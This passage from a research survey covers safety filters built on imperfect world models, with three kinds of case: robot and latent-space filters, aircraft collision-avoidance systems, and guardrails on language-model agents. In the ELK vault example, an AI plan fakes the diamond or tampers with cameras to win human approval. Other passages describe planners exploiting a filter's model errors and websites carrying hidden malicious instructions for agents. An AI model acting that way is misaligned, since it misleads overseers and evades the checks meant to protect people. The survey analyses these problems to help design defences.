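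The share of misses over T steps must then lie within (0.8 + 0.05)/(0.05T) = 17/T of the target, wherever the data come from. The share can therefore be at most 37 per cent after 100 steps and 21.7 per cent after 1,000.

Huriot and colleagues trained a filter on a simulated car moving at constant speed, then made the speed and steering vary at random. In runs of about 600 steps, the car spent an average of 17.8 steps in unsafe states without a filter, 3.4 with an ordinary latent filter and 2.4 with ACoFi. In a harder driving task, the car spent 140 of 1,000 steps in unsafe states with the ordinary filter and between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on α. Both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached in this task from six per run to about one.

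In these results, "unsafe" means that the learned safety value was too low, not that the car hit something. That value may be wrong, and it was used both to control the car and to measure its safety. The guarantee also refers to that value. The random changes in speed averaged out to zero, so they were an easier test than a lasting change would be.

### Comparing predictions with observations

*When World Models Lie* uses a more direct signal. At each step, Cao and Bansal's filter compares the latent that the world model predicted with the latent that the encoder computes from the new camera image. One cycle works as follows:

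1. The encoder computes the current latent z from the new observation.
2. The filter measures the distance between z and the latent predicted for this moment, and adds this error to a list.
3. It chooses a radius from the past errors by adaptive conformal inference, up to a fixed maximum.
4. The world model predicts the next latent if the planner's action goes ahead.
5. The filter searches all latents within the radius of this prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
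6. If that value is above a threshold, the filter passes the action. Otherwise it switches to the backup policy.

The radius grows as predictions get worse, so the filter accounts for worse outcomes. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves much like an ordinary latent filter. The filter starts each run with the maximum radius because it has no prediction errors to use yet.

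The region around the prediction resembles a tube, but its size comes from recent errors, not a worst-case bound. The maximum radius keeps the search away from latents that don't correspond to any real situation. For each recording held out of training, Cao and Bansal find the radius that contains all but a fraction β of the errors. They then choose a maximum large enough for all but a fraction c of the recordings.

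Their theorem limits how often the true error exceeds the radius. With probability at least 1 − c, the share of such misses over T steps is at most

α + β + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ).

The proof adds the bounds on two kinds of miss. The error exceeds the radius chosen by the adaptive rule in a share of at most α plus the last term. It exceeds the maximum radius in a share of at most β if the new run resembles the calibration recordings.

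The real robot's settings are c = β = 0.25, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. With these, the theorem guarantees with 75 per cent probability that the fraction of steps that are misses is at most 0.45 + 17/T. The robot makes 15 decisions per second, so for the first two seconds this limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The simulation settings give a stronger limit of 0.30 + 17/T, with 95 per cent probability.

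Even a strong limit on misses would not guarantee safety. The misses may come at the most dangerous moments, and the safety value can be wrong anywhere inside the radius because the filter learned it from the same faulty world model. A change in the system's dynamics can also make a run unlike the calibration recordings, which removes the basis for β. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee.

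The comparison also can't reveal a danger that the encoder discards, such as the position of Mootz and colleagues' cart.

### A slippery zone and two robot arms

Cao and Bansal first tried their filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. After training the world model on 1,500 recordings, they added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. With either UNISafe or ACoFi, the car hit the obstacle.

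When the car entered the zone, UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed, and the score stayed below the threshold until the collision. Cao and Bansal call the ensemble "confidently wrong". This is probably because the zone changed how the car moved but not what the networks received as input. The networks had plenty of data for such images and actions, so their predictions still agreed on the car's usual motion.

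ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Its safety value came from the same wrong world model, and each updated estimate was at least as high as the one before. The gap between predicted and observed latents grew sharply in the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time. This case study explains how each signal behaves, but it doesn't measure how often the filters fail.

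Their next test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They kept the arm's physics unchanged and disturbed the world model, either by changing its time steps from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or by giving it camera images that were two or four steps old.

With these disturbances, Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or an ordinary latent filter. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but the arm often stalled because UNISafe's networks disagreed so often that the filter kept treating the situation as a failure and switching to the backup policy. This kind of signal, which was too weak in the slippery zone, was too strong here. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished under the disturbances, partly because the planner had never learned to resume after an intervention. They argue that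 an unfinished task is better than a broken vase because the robot can try again.

On a real arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal collected 20 failing and 20 successful sequences of commands for each of three conditions, and replayed every sequence with four filters, which makes 480 runs. The results for the failing sequences were:

- In normal conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures.
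- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the ordinary latent filter prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many.
- When the images were ten steps old, or two-thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

UNISafe didn't stall in these runs. But a replay follows its recorded commands whatever the robot does, so the experiment couldn't reveal the repeated interventions that caused the stalling in simulation. It therefore tests whether a filter can interrupt a bad sequence, but not how well a planner and filter work together over time.

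The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per decision, roughly twice as long as the others. It had 67 milliseconds available at 15 decisions per second, so this was fast enough, but the extra time would matter on a faster robot.

### Switching to a better model

A filter can also use prediction errors to choose a better model instead of a larger margin. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) gives a barrier filter many candidate models, which might each assume a different wind force. At every step, the filter ranks the models by how well they predicted the last few movements. It then requires the planner's action to be safe under the best model, or under every model that did nearly as well.

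A small drone flew past an obstacle eight times with each filter while a fan blew it towards the obstacle. With a fixed model that ignored the wind, the drone crossed the safety limit in six flights. With the adaptive filter, which compared 250,000 models using the last three movements, it never crossed the limit. In another test, the drone stayed within the limit while carrying a weight that swung from a rope, and the researchers then cut the rope in mid-flight to change the drone's dynamics again.

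In a simulated obstacle course with shifting winds and an unknown load, the adaptive filter brought the drone safely to its goal from all 26 starting points. A robust filter with fixed worst-case bounds on wind and drag also kept the drone safe every time, but only by making it climb out of the arena, and the drone never reached the goal.

The filter's guarantee holds only if the set always contains a model that doesn't overestimate the real system's safety, the filter keeps that model after ranking, and some action satisfies all the conditions. AL-Sunni and colleagues choose the cut-off for "nearly as well" by experiment, so nothing ensures that the filter keeps that model.

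### Errors that appear too late

A filter that learns from its prediction errors can respond only after an error appears, and some errors appear only when the filter intervenes. For example, the filter that assumes dry-road braking on a wet road predicts the car's position correctly while the car holds its speed, so neither a growing radius nor a set of candidate models would make it more cautious. The error appears only when the filter brakes hard, and by then the car is too close to stop. Gentle braking beforehand wouldn't have revealed the error, because wet tyres can deliver it.

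The drone and the slippery car were easier cases because the wind and the extra speed affected every movement from the start, so the filter had a few steps to measure the error before the obstacle was too close.

None of the planners in these experiments searched for the filter's errors. Sahin and colleagues' professional driver came closest, but was trying to leave the corridor, not to find manoeuvres for which the assumed friction was wrong. Cao and Bansal's replayed commands couldn't adapt to the filter.

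A planner that could predict the world model's errors would be a harder test for this kind of filter. It could keep to movements that the model predicts well, which would shrink the radius, and then propose a harmful action whose outcome the model predicts incorrectly. The limit on misses could still hold, because it restricts only the share of misses, not when they occur.

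## Aircraft collision-avoidance systems in service

Some fighter jets carry a safety filter that can take control from the planner, in this case the pilot. The pilot can see the terrain and knows the reason for a steep dive, while the filter has only a stored map and a simple model of the aircraft. But pilots sometimes black out in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain, and Air Force Magazine attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to it.

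### The F-16's escape manoeuvre

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16s in September 2014. It works much like model predictive shielding with a single backup policy, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). The software repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. GPS and inertial sensors measure the aircraft's position and motion.
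2. A model of the aircraft predicts the path it would follow if the escape manoeuvre began now.
3. The software finds the highest ground near that path on a digital map, which the pilot loads before take-off.
4. If the path would hit the ground, the flight computer carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

The pilot gets a brief warning first, can pull up harder than the computer does, and can switch the system off.

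The model only has to predict this one manoeuvre, and the computer flies it the same way each time, so engineers can measure it repeatedly and fit the model to the results. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, a guide to a related system called openGCAS, recommends fitting the model to one set of flights or simulations and checking it on another. The software then adds a buffer to the terrain height to cover processing delays and errors in the position, the model and the map. The buffer serves the same purpose as a tube, but engineers size it from measured errors rather than a proof. A couple of hundred feet is usually enough.

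Auto GCAS decides when to act based on the time left before a recovery becomes impossible, rather than on altitude as earlier systems did, because the height a jet loses in a pull-up depends heavily on its speed and dive angle. For a jet diving at 820 feet per second (about 490 knots), a 5 g pull-up follows a circle with a radius of roughly v²/4g, or 5,200 feet, since gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull. The height lost is the radius times (1 − cos θ), where θ is the dive angle. That is about 80 feet for a 10° dive and 2,600 feet for a 60° dive, before adding the height lost while rolling level. An altitude limit high enough for the steep dive would interrupt almost all low flying.

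### Why false refusals mattered so much

The F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed despite them. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, cite research that puts incapacitation after a blackout at 28 seconds. The systems also warned too early, so pilots learned to ignore them or turned them off.

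Pilots and engineers call a needless intervention a nuisance. It is a false refusal, and if it leads a pilot to switch the filter off, the pilot loses its protection against any later danger. Burns's team therefore required "nuisance free" operation.

To measure this, the team had pilots dive towards the ground at many angles. The pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact, so a takeover before that point would interfere with their flying. The team designed Auto GCAS to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is too late for a pilot to recover but early enough for a computer.

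These times also determine how accurate the model has to be. In the 60° dive, the jet descends about 710 feet every second, and it loses 2,600 feet in the pull-up. Suppose the software is set to take over with half a second left. If the model underestimates the height lost in the pull-up by 360 feet, or about 14 per cent, the jet hits the ground. If it overestimates the loss by 710 feet, or about 27 per cent, the takeover comes one second early, with 1.5 seconds left, and starts to count as a nuisance. A simple model fitted to one manoeuvre can plausibly stay within these limits, and flight tests can check whether it does.

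Altunkaya and Ozkol report a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive". The aircraft's path must come down to the edge of the buffer without entering it, and at least one control must reach its permitted maximum on the way. A gentle early pull-up counts as a nuisance even if the danger is real, because the pilot could have waited and pulled harder. This favours filters that switch late over barrier filters that intervene early and gently, but a barrier filter can also be tuned to act late. Altunkaya and Ozkol tuned one this way, and it prevented a crash in 499 of 500 simulated F-16 dives.

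Some design rules put avoiding harm and needless interventions ahead of preventing crashes. openGCAS blocks its own takeover command if a sensor needed for the manoeuvre has failed or if the aircraft appears to be landing. The designers thus tolerate some missed interventions, partly so that pilots will leave the system on. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on whether it avoided needless interventions and recovered the aircraft much as they would have themselves.

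### Lives saved, and crashes it did not prevent

Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, reports that automatic ground collision avoidance saved seven aircraft and eight lives between 2014 and 2018. An undated AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives a higher total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Edwards AFB describes one case in which the system recovered a jet after its student pilot blacked out.

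It is hard to know how many of these aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but the count is more believable because the system takes over late. If it intervened ten seconds earlier, many of the counted saves could be dives that the pilot was about to end anyway. In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If emergencies in service were like those tests, the true failure rate would be below about 0.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

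There is less evidence on crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) states that no aircraft with the system had flown into terrain under control, but it relies on a source from 2021. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* likewise reports a fatality rate of zero from such accidents in the F-16 since installation. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. Crashes with other causes, such as collisions between aircraft, are not failures of the system. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, while the Air Force was still installing Auto GCAS, and a pilot saved by the system wrote that earlier installation might have prevented both deaths.

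Auto GCAS is the best evidence that a filter with a simple model can protect a planner that has much more information, but its low failure rate with pilots can't be assumed to hold for a planner that gains by flying closer to the ground. Fighter pilots get into danger by accident. They have no reason to look for dives in which the model is wrong, because exploiting the error would make them crash. The delivery robot that learned to cross a polished floor had a reason to exploit its filter's error, because doing so let it earn more reward.

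### Poor predictions and a fast refresh rate

Bombers and transport aircraft often can't climb steeply enough to clear a mountain, so they may need to turn away. Gahan's system predicted five escape paths for a Learjet, each 30 seconds long, and added a 200-foot buffer to the terrain. It took over only when all five paths led into terrain, and then flew the one with the longest time until impact.

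In flight tests, the prediction errors were larger than expected and missed the accuracy target. Yet when the system recalculated its paths 12.5 times a second, the fastest rate available, the aircraft cleared the terrain in every test and the system showed no tendency to take over unnecessarily. A likely reason is that each new prediction started from the aircraft's measured state, so only errors that arose after the takeover could use up the buffer. The tests compared the flight path with stored terrain data, so they didn't measure how well the system handles errors in that data.

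### Fitting a model to a Cessna

Hook and colleagues evaluated a version for small private aircraft for the US Federal Aviation Administration. NASA wrote the software, and the researchers tested it with a Cessna 172. Unlike the F-16 version, this one predicts three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It waits until only one is still possible, then selects it.

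To tune the prediction model, the researchers built an autopilot for the escape maneuvers and flew it from many starting states in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. They adjusted the model until its predicted paths closely matched the simulated ones. The simulator still has hundreds of variables that the model lacks. For example, it represents the weight and position of each person and fuel tank, while the model has only the aircraft's total weight.

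They then compared the two in 645 trials. Each prediction includes a band of uncertainty on both sides that widens with distance, and the software checks the terrain only within this band. An aircraft that strays outside it could hit a hill that the software never considered. The main results were:

| What the researchers varied | When the aircraft left the band |
| --- | --- |
| Airspeed (14 values) | Left turn at 10 speeds, right turn at 5, straight climb at none |
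| Starting bank angle | Never within 35° of level, but by up to 600 feet at 60° |
| Wind | In turns with winds above 10 knots, by up to 200 feet |
| Ordinary loads (8 combinations) | Left turn with half of them, other escapes with none |
| Uneven loads from side to side | Each of the three escapes with at least one load |

The errors with ordinary loads grew with total weight, which the model includes but doesn't handle accurately enough. Uneven loads are a harder problem because the model has no variable for how weight is split between the wings. Vertical errors were mostly on the safe side. During tuning, the simulated aircraft always climbed better than the model predicted.

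### False refusals on real flights

To measure nuisance takeovers, Hook and colleagues ran the software on recorded flights by Cessna 172s near Van Nuys airport in California. The recordings came from the position and speed reports that aircraft broadcast by radio. None of these flights ended in a collision, so most takeovers would have been needless.

The software would have taken over at least once in 34 per cent of 8,241 flight segments. It would have done so 6,757 times in 3,377 hours, or about twice per flight hour. Most of these takeovers were near runways, often when a pilot was practising landings. The software already ignores alarms inside a rectangle around each known runway, which roughly halved the number of takeovers in one month's data, from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the remaining takeovers were just outside the rectangles.

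The true nuisance rate may differ somewhat. Some takeovers were justified, such as those during practice emergency landings away from a runway, and a few came from false altitude readings. The broadcasts don't include the bank angle, so the researchers estimated it, and they left out the wind. Even so, the rate is far too high for a system that pilots can turn off. Hook and colleagues add that an automatic pull-up during take-off or landing could itself be dangerous.

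Most of these nuisances have little to do with the aircraft model. The software can predict the Cessna's path correctly without any data on whether the pilot intends to land. It would need that intention as an input, or at least the position of every runway in use, rather than a better model of flight.

### Protection in simulated dives

Hook and colleagues ran 64,493 simulated flights over southern California because recorded flights can't show whether the system prevents crashes. In each simulation, one autopilot flew the Cessna towards the ground from a random starting state, and the recovery autopilot took over if the software triggered an escape. The software triggered 49,804 escapes, and the aircraft avoided the ground in 98.45 per cent of them.

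| Escape | Times used | Ground avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climbing left turn | 7,337 | 96.6% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 97.7% |
| Climbing right turn | 41,869 | 98.8% |

Left turns had the worst predictions and failed almost three times as often as right turns. Hook and colleagues think the model's tuning is the likely cause. Terrain may also contribute to the difference, because the software picks whichever escape remains possible longest and so may use left turns over different terrain than right turns. Many of the other failures happened in mountains or near stall speed.

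Most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer, partly because the climb predictions were pessimistic and the compressed terrain map was typically about 15 feet too high. Both errors make crashes less likely but nuisances more likely. Hook and colleagues suggest giving up some protection to reduce the nuisances.

The 98.45 per cent figure probably overstates how well the model would do on a real Cessna. The tuning data and the test results came from the same simulator, so the test couldn't reveal differences between the simulator and the aircraft. Every run also used the same light load, with one pilot and no luggage, although errors in the earlier trials were larger at higher weights.

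The figure is also an average over random dives. A planner that searched for the filter's mistakes could choose a heavy load, a low speed and a mountain valley where only a left turn was possible, and no test measured the failure rate for that combination.

### Checking ACAS X against a separate model

Filters that prevent collisions between aircraft face the further difficulty of predicting what another pilot will do. The FAA developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft must carry. Both advise the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, but neither takes over the controls, so their protection depends on the pilot's response.

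ACAS X looks up its advice in a very large table of scores. Its designers wrote a model that gives probabilities for how the two aircraft might move, and a computer used it to calculate a score for each piece of advice in each situation. The scoring applies a large penalty to near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It also applies a small penalty to alerts, which discourages unnecessary ones.

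Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked this table against a separate, simpler model in which the other aircraft flies in a straight line. The pilot who receives the advice may take a few seconds to respond, then accelerates up or down at g/4 or more until reaching the advised vertical speed. From these assumptions, they derived formulas for when each piece of advice is safe, and proved the formulas correct with a computer program that checks every step of the proof.

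The distance at which advice is safe depends heavily on how the pilot is assumed to respond. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft gains 100 feet in 5.6 seconds, so the advice is safe when the aircraft are at least 4,900 feet apart. If the model includes a three-second delay, during which the pilot may accelerate downwards at up to g/3, gaining the 100 feet takes about 17 seconds in the worst case, and the advice has to come when the aircraft are about 14,100 feet apart.

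Jeannin and colleagues compared the formulas with the table at all 648.6 billion of its grid points. With a three-second delay, the two disagreed at 15.2 billion points, or 2.3 per cent. At these points, the formulas couldn't confirm that the table's advice was safe, but some other advice would have been safe. The remaining 97.7 per cent includes points where no advice could be proved safe.

In one disagreement, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. Without any advice, they would have passed through the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. The table's advice was "Do Not Climb". If the pilot levelled off in response, the other aircraft would descend to the same height about 20 seconds later, just as the two met. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly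 to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

The 2.3 per cent is not a collision rate, because many of the grid points describe situations that rarely occur and the proof assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever. In many of the disagreements, ACAS X would have corrected its advice later. The comparison could also miss problems, because it assumed perfect sensors and did not cover situations between the grid points.

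The simpler model was accurate enough to find mistakes in a table that a computer had optimised using a different model. It was useful because it was separate from the designers' own model. A check with that model might have repeated the timing error. Jeannin and colleagues also discussed using the formulas during flight to replace any advice that falls outside the proven regions. That would put a small verified filter around a complicated adviser, as in the Simplex architecture.

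The largest gap in the proof was the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed it by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible choices. The paper proved that from certain starting positions, the pilot who receives the advice always has a way to avoid a near-collision. Unlike flight records, such a proof can cover an opponent that searches for weaknesses. However, it requires a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, and there may be no safe response if that aircraft is more agile than the one trying to avoid it.

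## Arguments and tests with software agents

An aircraft filter can be simple because the equations of motion are known. Nobody has equations for what happens after an AI agent deletes a log file, shares a document or answers someone's email, so a filter for such an agent has to rely on a learned model or a person's judgement. Either may capture less of the situation than the agent's own model does.

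### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary case in which a person has the simpler model. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. A learned predictor uses a camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search then picks the sequence of actions with the best rating.

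Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the judges can rely only on the video. If a sequence replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, the video can still look perfect and the judges will approve it. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show once it stops showing the real room. The judges' approval is therefore a false acceptance caused by a model gap.

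The vault is a worse case than the delivery robot on the polished floor because the judges' approval is the goal. The search therefore favours plans they overrate, much as one would expect from the theorem on model exploitation.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras and have them watch each other, but they don't want to depend on this because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all the sensors. They also think it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Extra sensors also help only if people can interpret them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone that sends its laser range measurements to a person who can't read them. The person has the same data as the drone but a much poorer idea of what is in front of it.

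Another reply is to avoid planners whose plans nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues answer that if such planners are very effective, someone will probably deploy them anyway. Even if this prediction about incentives is right, a designer who can choose a simpler planner still has good reason to do so.

### Asking the predictor what it represents

The report's own approach is to train an extra network, called a reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly:

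- A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One family of proposals required the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond, and raises the screen faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. A human simulator would report a theft nine times and then suddenly report that the diamond is safe, while a direct translator would give nearly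 the same answer every time. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The predictor might store what it represents as something like sentences, in which inserting "not" is a tiny change with a large effect on the meaning, so honest answers would also change suddenly.

The page lists counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, but the Center counts a method as broken if it fails in any plausible case, however unusual. The counterexamples therefore don't show how often a method would fail. A theorem by Friedl and colleagues has a similar limit. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training might still work most of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings.

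### Checking actions against an explicit world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to check an AI system's outputs against a separate model that people can inspect. Their design has three parts:

- The world model predicts how the system's outputs would affect the world.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
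- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In one of their examples, an AI system screens DNA orders. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model relates molecular structures to disease.

This is a safety filter in very general form, and it meets the objection that the world is too complicated for any such model to include everything that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers. The model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is unreliable. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

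(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of 0.1 per cent, this is only 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. To reach 99 per cent, ε would have to be about 0.001 per cent. People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, so the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the plan must then be safe under each. The shield for the hot-water tank treated outflow this way and therefore blocked some safe actions.

They also argue that an AI system could become a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that outsiders can at least examine those assumptions when the model is explicit.

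The argument from dangerous planners is the weakest of these, because the accurate model might exist only inside the planner. Dalrymple and colleagues want a checking model that people can understand, and they concede that this may sometimes make it less accurate. A readable checker used with a more accurate planner has the same problem as the judges of the vault. The formula is sound, but someone has to know ε for the actions this planner will choose, and it may not be possible to learn that from records of ordinary operation.

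The paper recommends monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The paper sets out a research programme and includes no experiments.

### Predicting consequences in words

Engineers usually call a filter on a language-model agent a guardrail. Most guardrails are reactive, judging an action from the present situation without predicting what will follow. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one that reads the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action. If it blocks the action, it returns a reason and the agent proposes another.

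Such a guardrail can miss delayed harm. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) saw an agent try to change a computer's main version of Python, a programming language, to get one project running. The change looked harmless but would have broken other services on the machine. Their guardrail, also called SafePred, uses a language model to predict how an action will affect the screen and the rest of the task, and to list any written safety rules the action would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent gets the explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

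The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and the predictor was Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so nobody outside the company can say which model is larger. On a set of ordinary computer tasks, the share in which the agent followed the safety rules rose from 87 to 99 per cent, as judged by another language model. The share completed rose from 22 to 35 per cent. On websites with hidden malicious instructions, compliance rose from 55 to 98 per cent.

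Chen and colleagues also had several guardrails label each action in recorded runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the safe actions. It labelled 90.6 per cent of all actions correctly, compared with 89.5 per cent for the best reactive guardrail, so prediction added little in this test.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the predictor, which comes close to varying the crudeness of a filter's model. With four less capable predictors, including models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, compliance on the ordinary tasks was between 92 and 94 per cent, compared with 95 per cent when they used no predictor and added general safety instructions to the agent's prompt. Task completion with these predictors was between 19 and 24 per cent, about what the agent achieved with no guardrail. They explain that small models without special training often misclassified reasonable exploration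 as dangerous. A cruder model led to more false refusals here, as it often does in physical filters.

### A small predictor beside a large agent

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that is closer to a latent safety filter. A language model with 4 billion parameters turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, and a small network keeps a running summary. From this summary, the guardrail predicts the next latent, then scores the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over earlier steps. Such risk can build up when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file.

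One check takes about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same tests. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and used the same thresholds on three others:

| Benchmark | Harmful runs caught by DreamGuard | Safe runs it flagged | Harmful runs caught by SafePred | Safe runs it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyDrift | 96% | 4% | 37% | 44% |
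| AgentDojo | 77% | 29% | 34% | 5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74% | 14% | 38% | 1% |
| ASSE-Security | 77% | 10% | 15% | 31% |

The benchmark counts a harmful run as caught if the guardrail intervenes at any point, even too late. SafePred did far worse on it than in its developers' tests, which used different tasks and measured how the agent behaved after receiving advice. Evidently, a guardrail's score on one benchmark does not reliably predict its score on another.

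Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard on ASSE-Security without its prediction of the next latent. This version caught 76 per cent of harmful runs, compared with 77 per cent for the full version, but flagged 25 per cent of safe runs instead of 10, so prediction mainly prevented false refusals in this test.

When DreamGuard protected a live agent running on GPT-5.1, which is almost certainly a much larger model, the safety rate was 73 per cent and the agent kept 90 per cent of its usefulness on harmless tasks. That was the best combination among the guardrails tested, but DreamGuard still failed to stop more than a quarter of the unsafe cases.

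### Reversed predictions and exact ones

A better safety score with a predictive guardrail doesn't prove the predictions were right. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* by tampering with the predictions. In most of their experiments the agent and the predictor were the same model, so the filter's model was no cruder than the planner's, though both could make the same mistakes.

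In simulated office work, a guardrail that could block actions raised the safety scores of all four agents by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell for three of them, and the system processed about six times as much text. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one agent and fell for the other three.

Zhao and colleagues then changed what the guardrail told one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, during the office work:

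| Guardrail's feedback | Safety score | Task completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed verdict and explanation | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a copy of the system | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The unrelated explanation is weaker evidence against prediction than it first appears, because the guardrail still blocked the actions that the predictor rated risky. The reversed verdict is more informative, because that guardrail blocked actions rated safe and allowed those rated dangerous, yet had the highest safety score in the table. Most actions are presumably harmless, so blocking the ones rated safe left the agent able to do very little, with few chances to break rules.

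The last row comes close to removing the model gap for a single step. The guardrail tried each action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system, and checked what happened. This was no safer than the ordinary prediction. Either the sandbox's safety checks missed some violations, or many of the remaining violations had causes other than errors in predicting the next step. In separate tests on recorded runs, several predictors missed many more risks when they had to predict further ahead. Their overall accuracy sometimes stayed high because most actions were safe, and a predictor gets those right by raising no alarm.

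Advice can also make an agent less careful. In some runs where consulting the predictor was optional, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and carried out its original action without further checks.

### Error, bound and backup

A tube requires model error to be measured in units that matter for safety, such as metres from a wall, but predictions about software have no such unit. Lin and colleagues train their model by comparing lists of numbers that represent the predicted and actual observations, but two screens can have very similar numbers even if one shows a private link and the other a public one. Researchers therefore count how many labelled harms a guardrail catches, and the count applies only to the kinds of harm in the test.

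None of these guardrails has a proven limit on the harm it misses. DreamGuard uses conformal calibration on safe runs. It takes the highest score from each run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of safe runs would trigger an alarm. This limits false refusals, whereas the calibration in the maze with the block limited false acceptances. The limit on false refusals requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and DreamGuard flagged 4 per cent of safe runs on SafetyDrift but 29 per cent on AgentDojo.

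These tests also provide little evidence about exploitation. Some included attackers who tried to mislead the agent, but no agent had trained behind the guardrail, so none had the chance to learn where it fails.

Software makes backup actions easier, because refusing a command, such as one to delete a file, usually leaves everything as it was. But waiting isn't always safe, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

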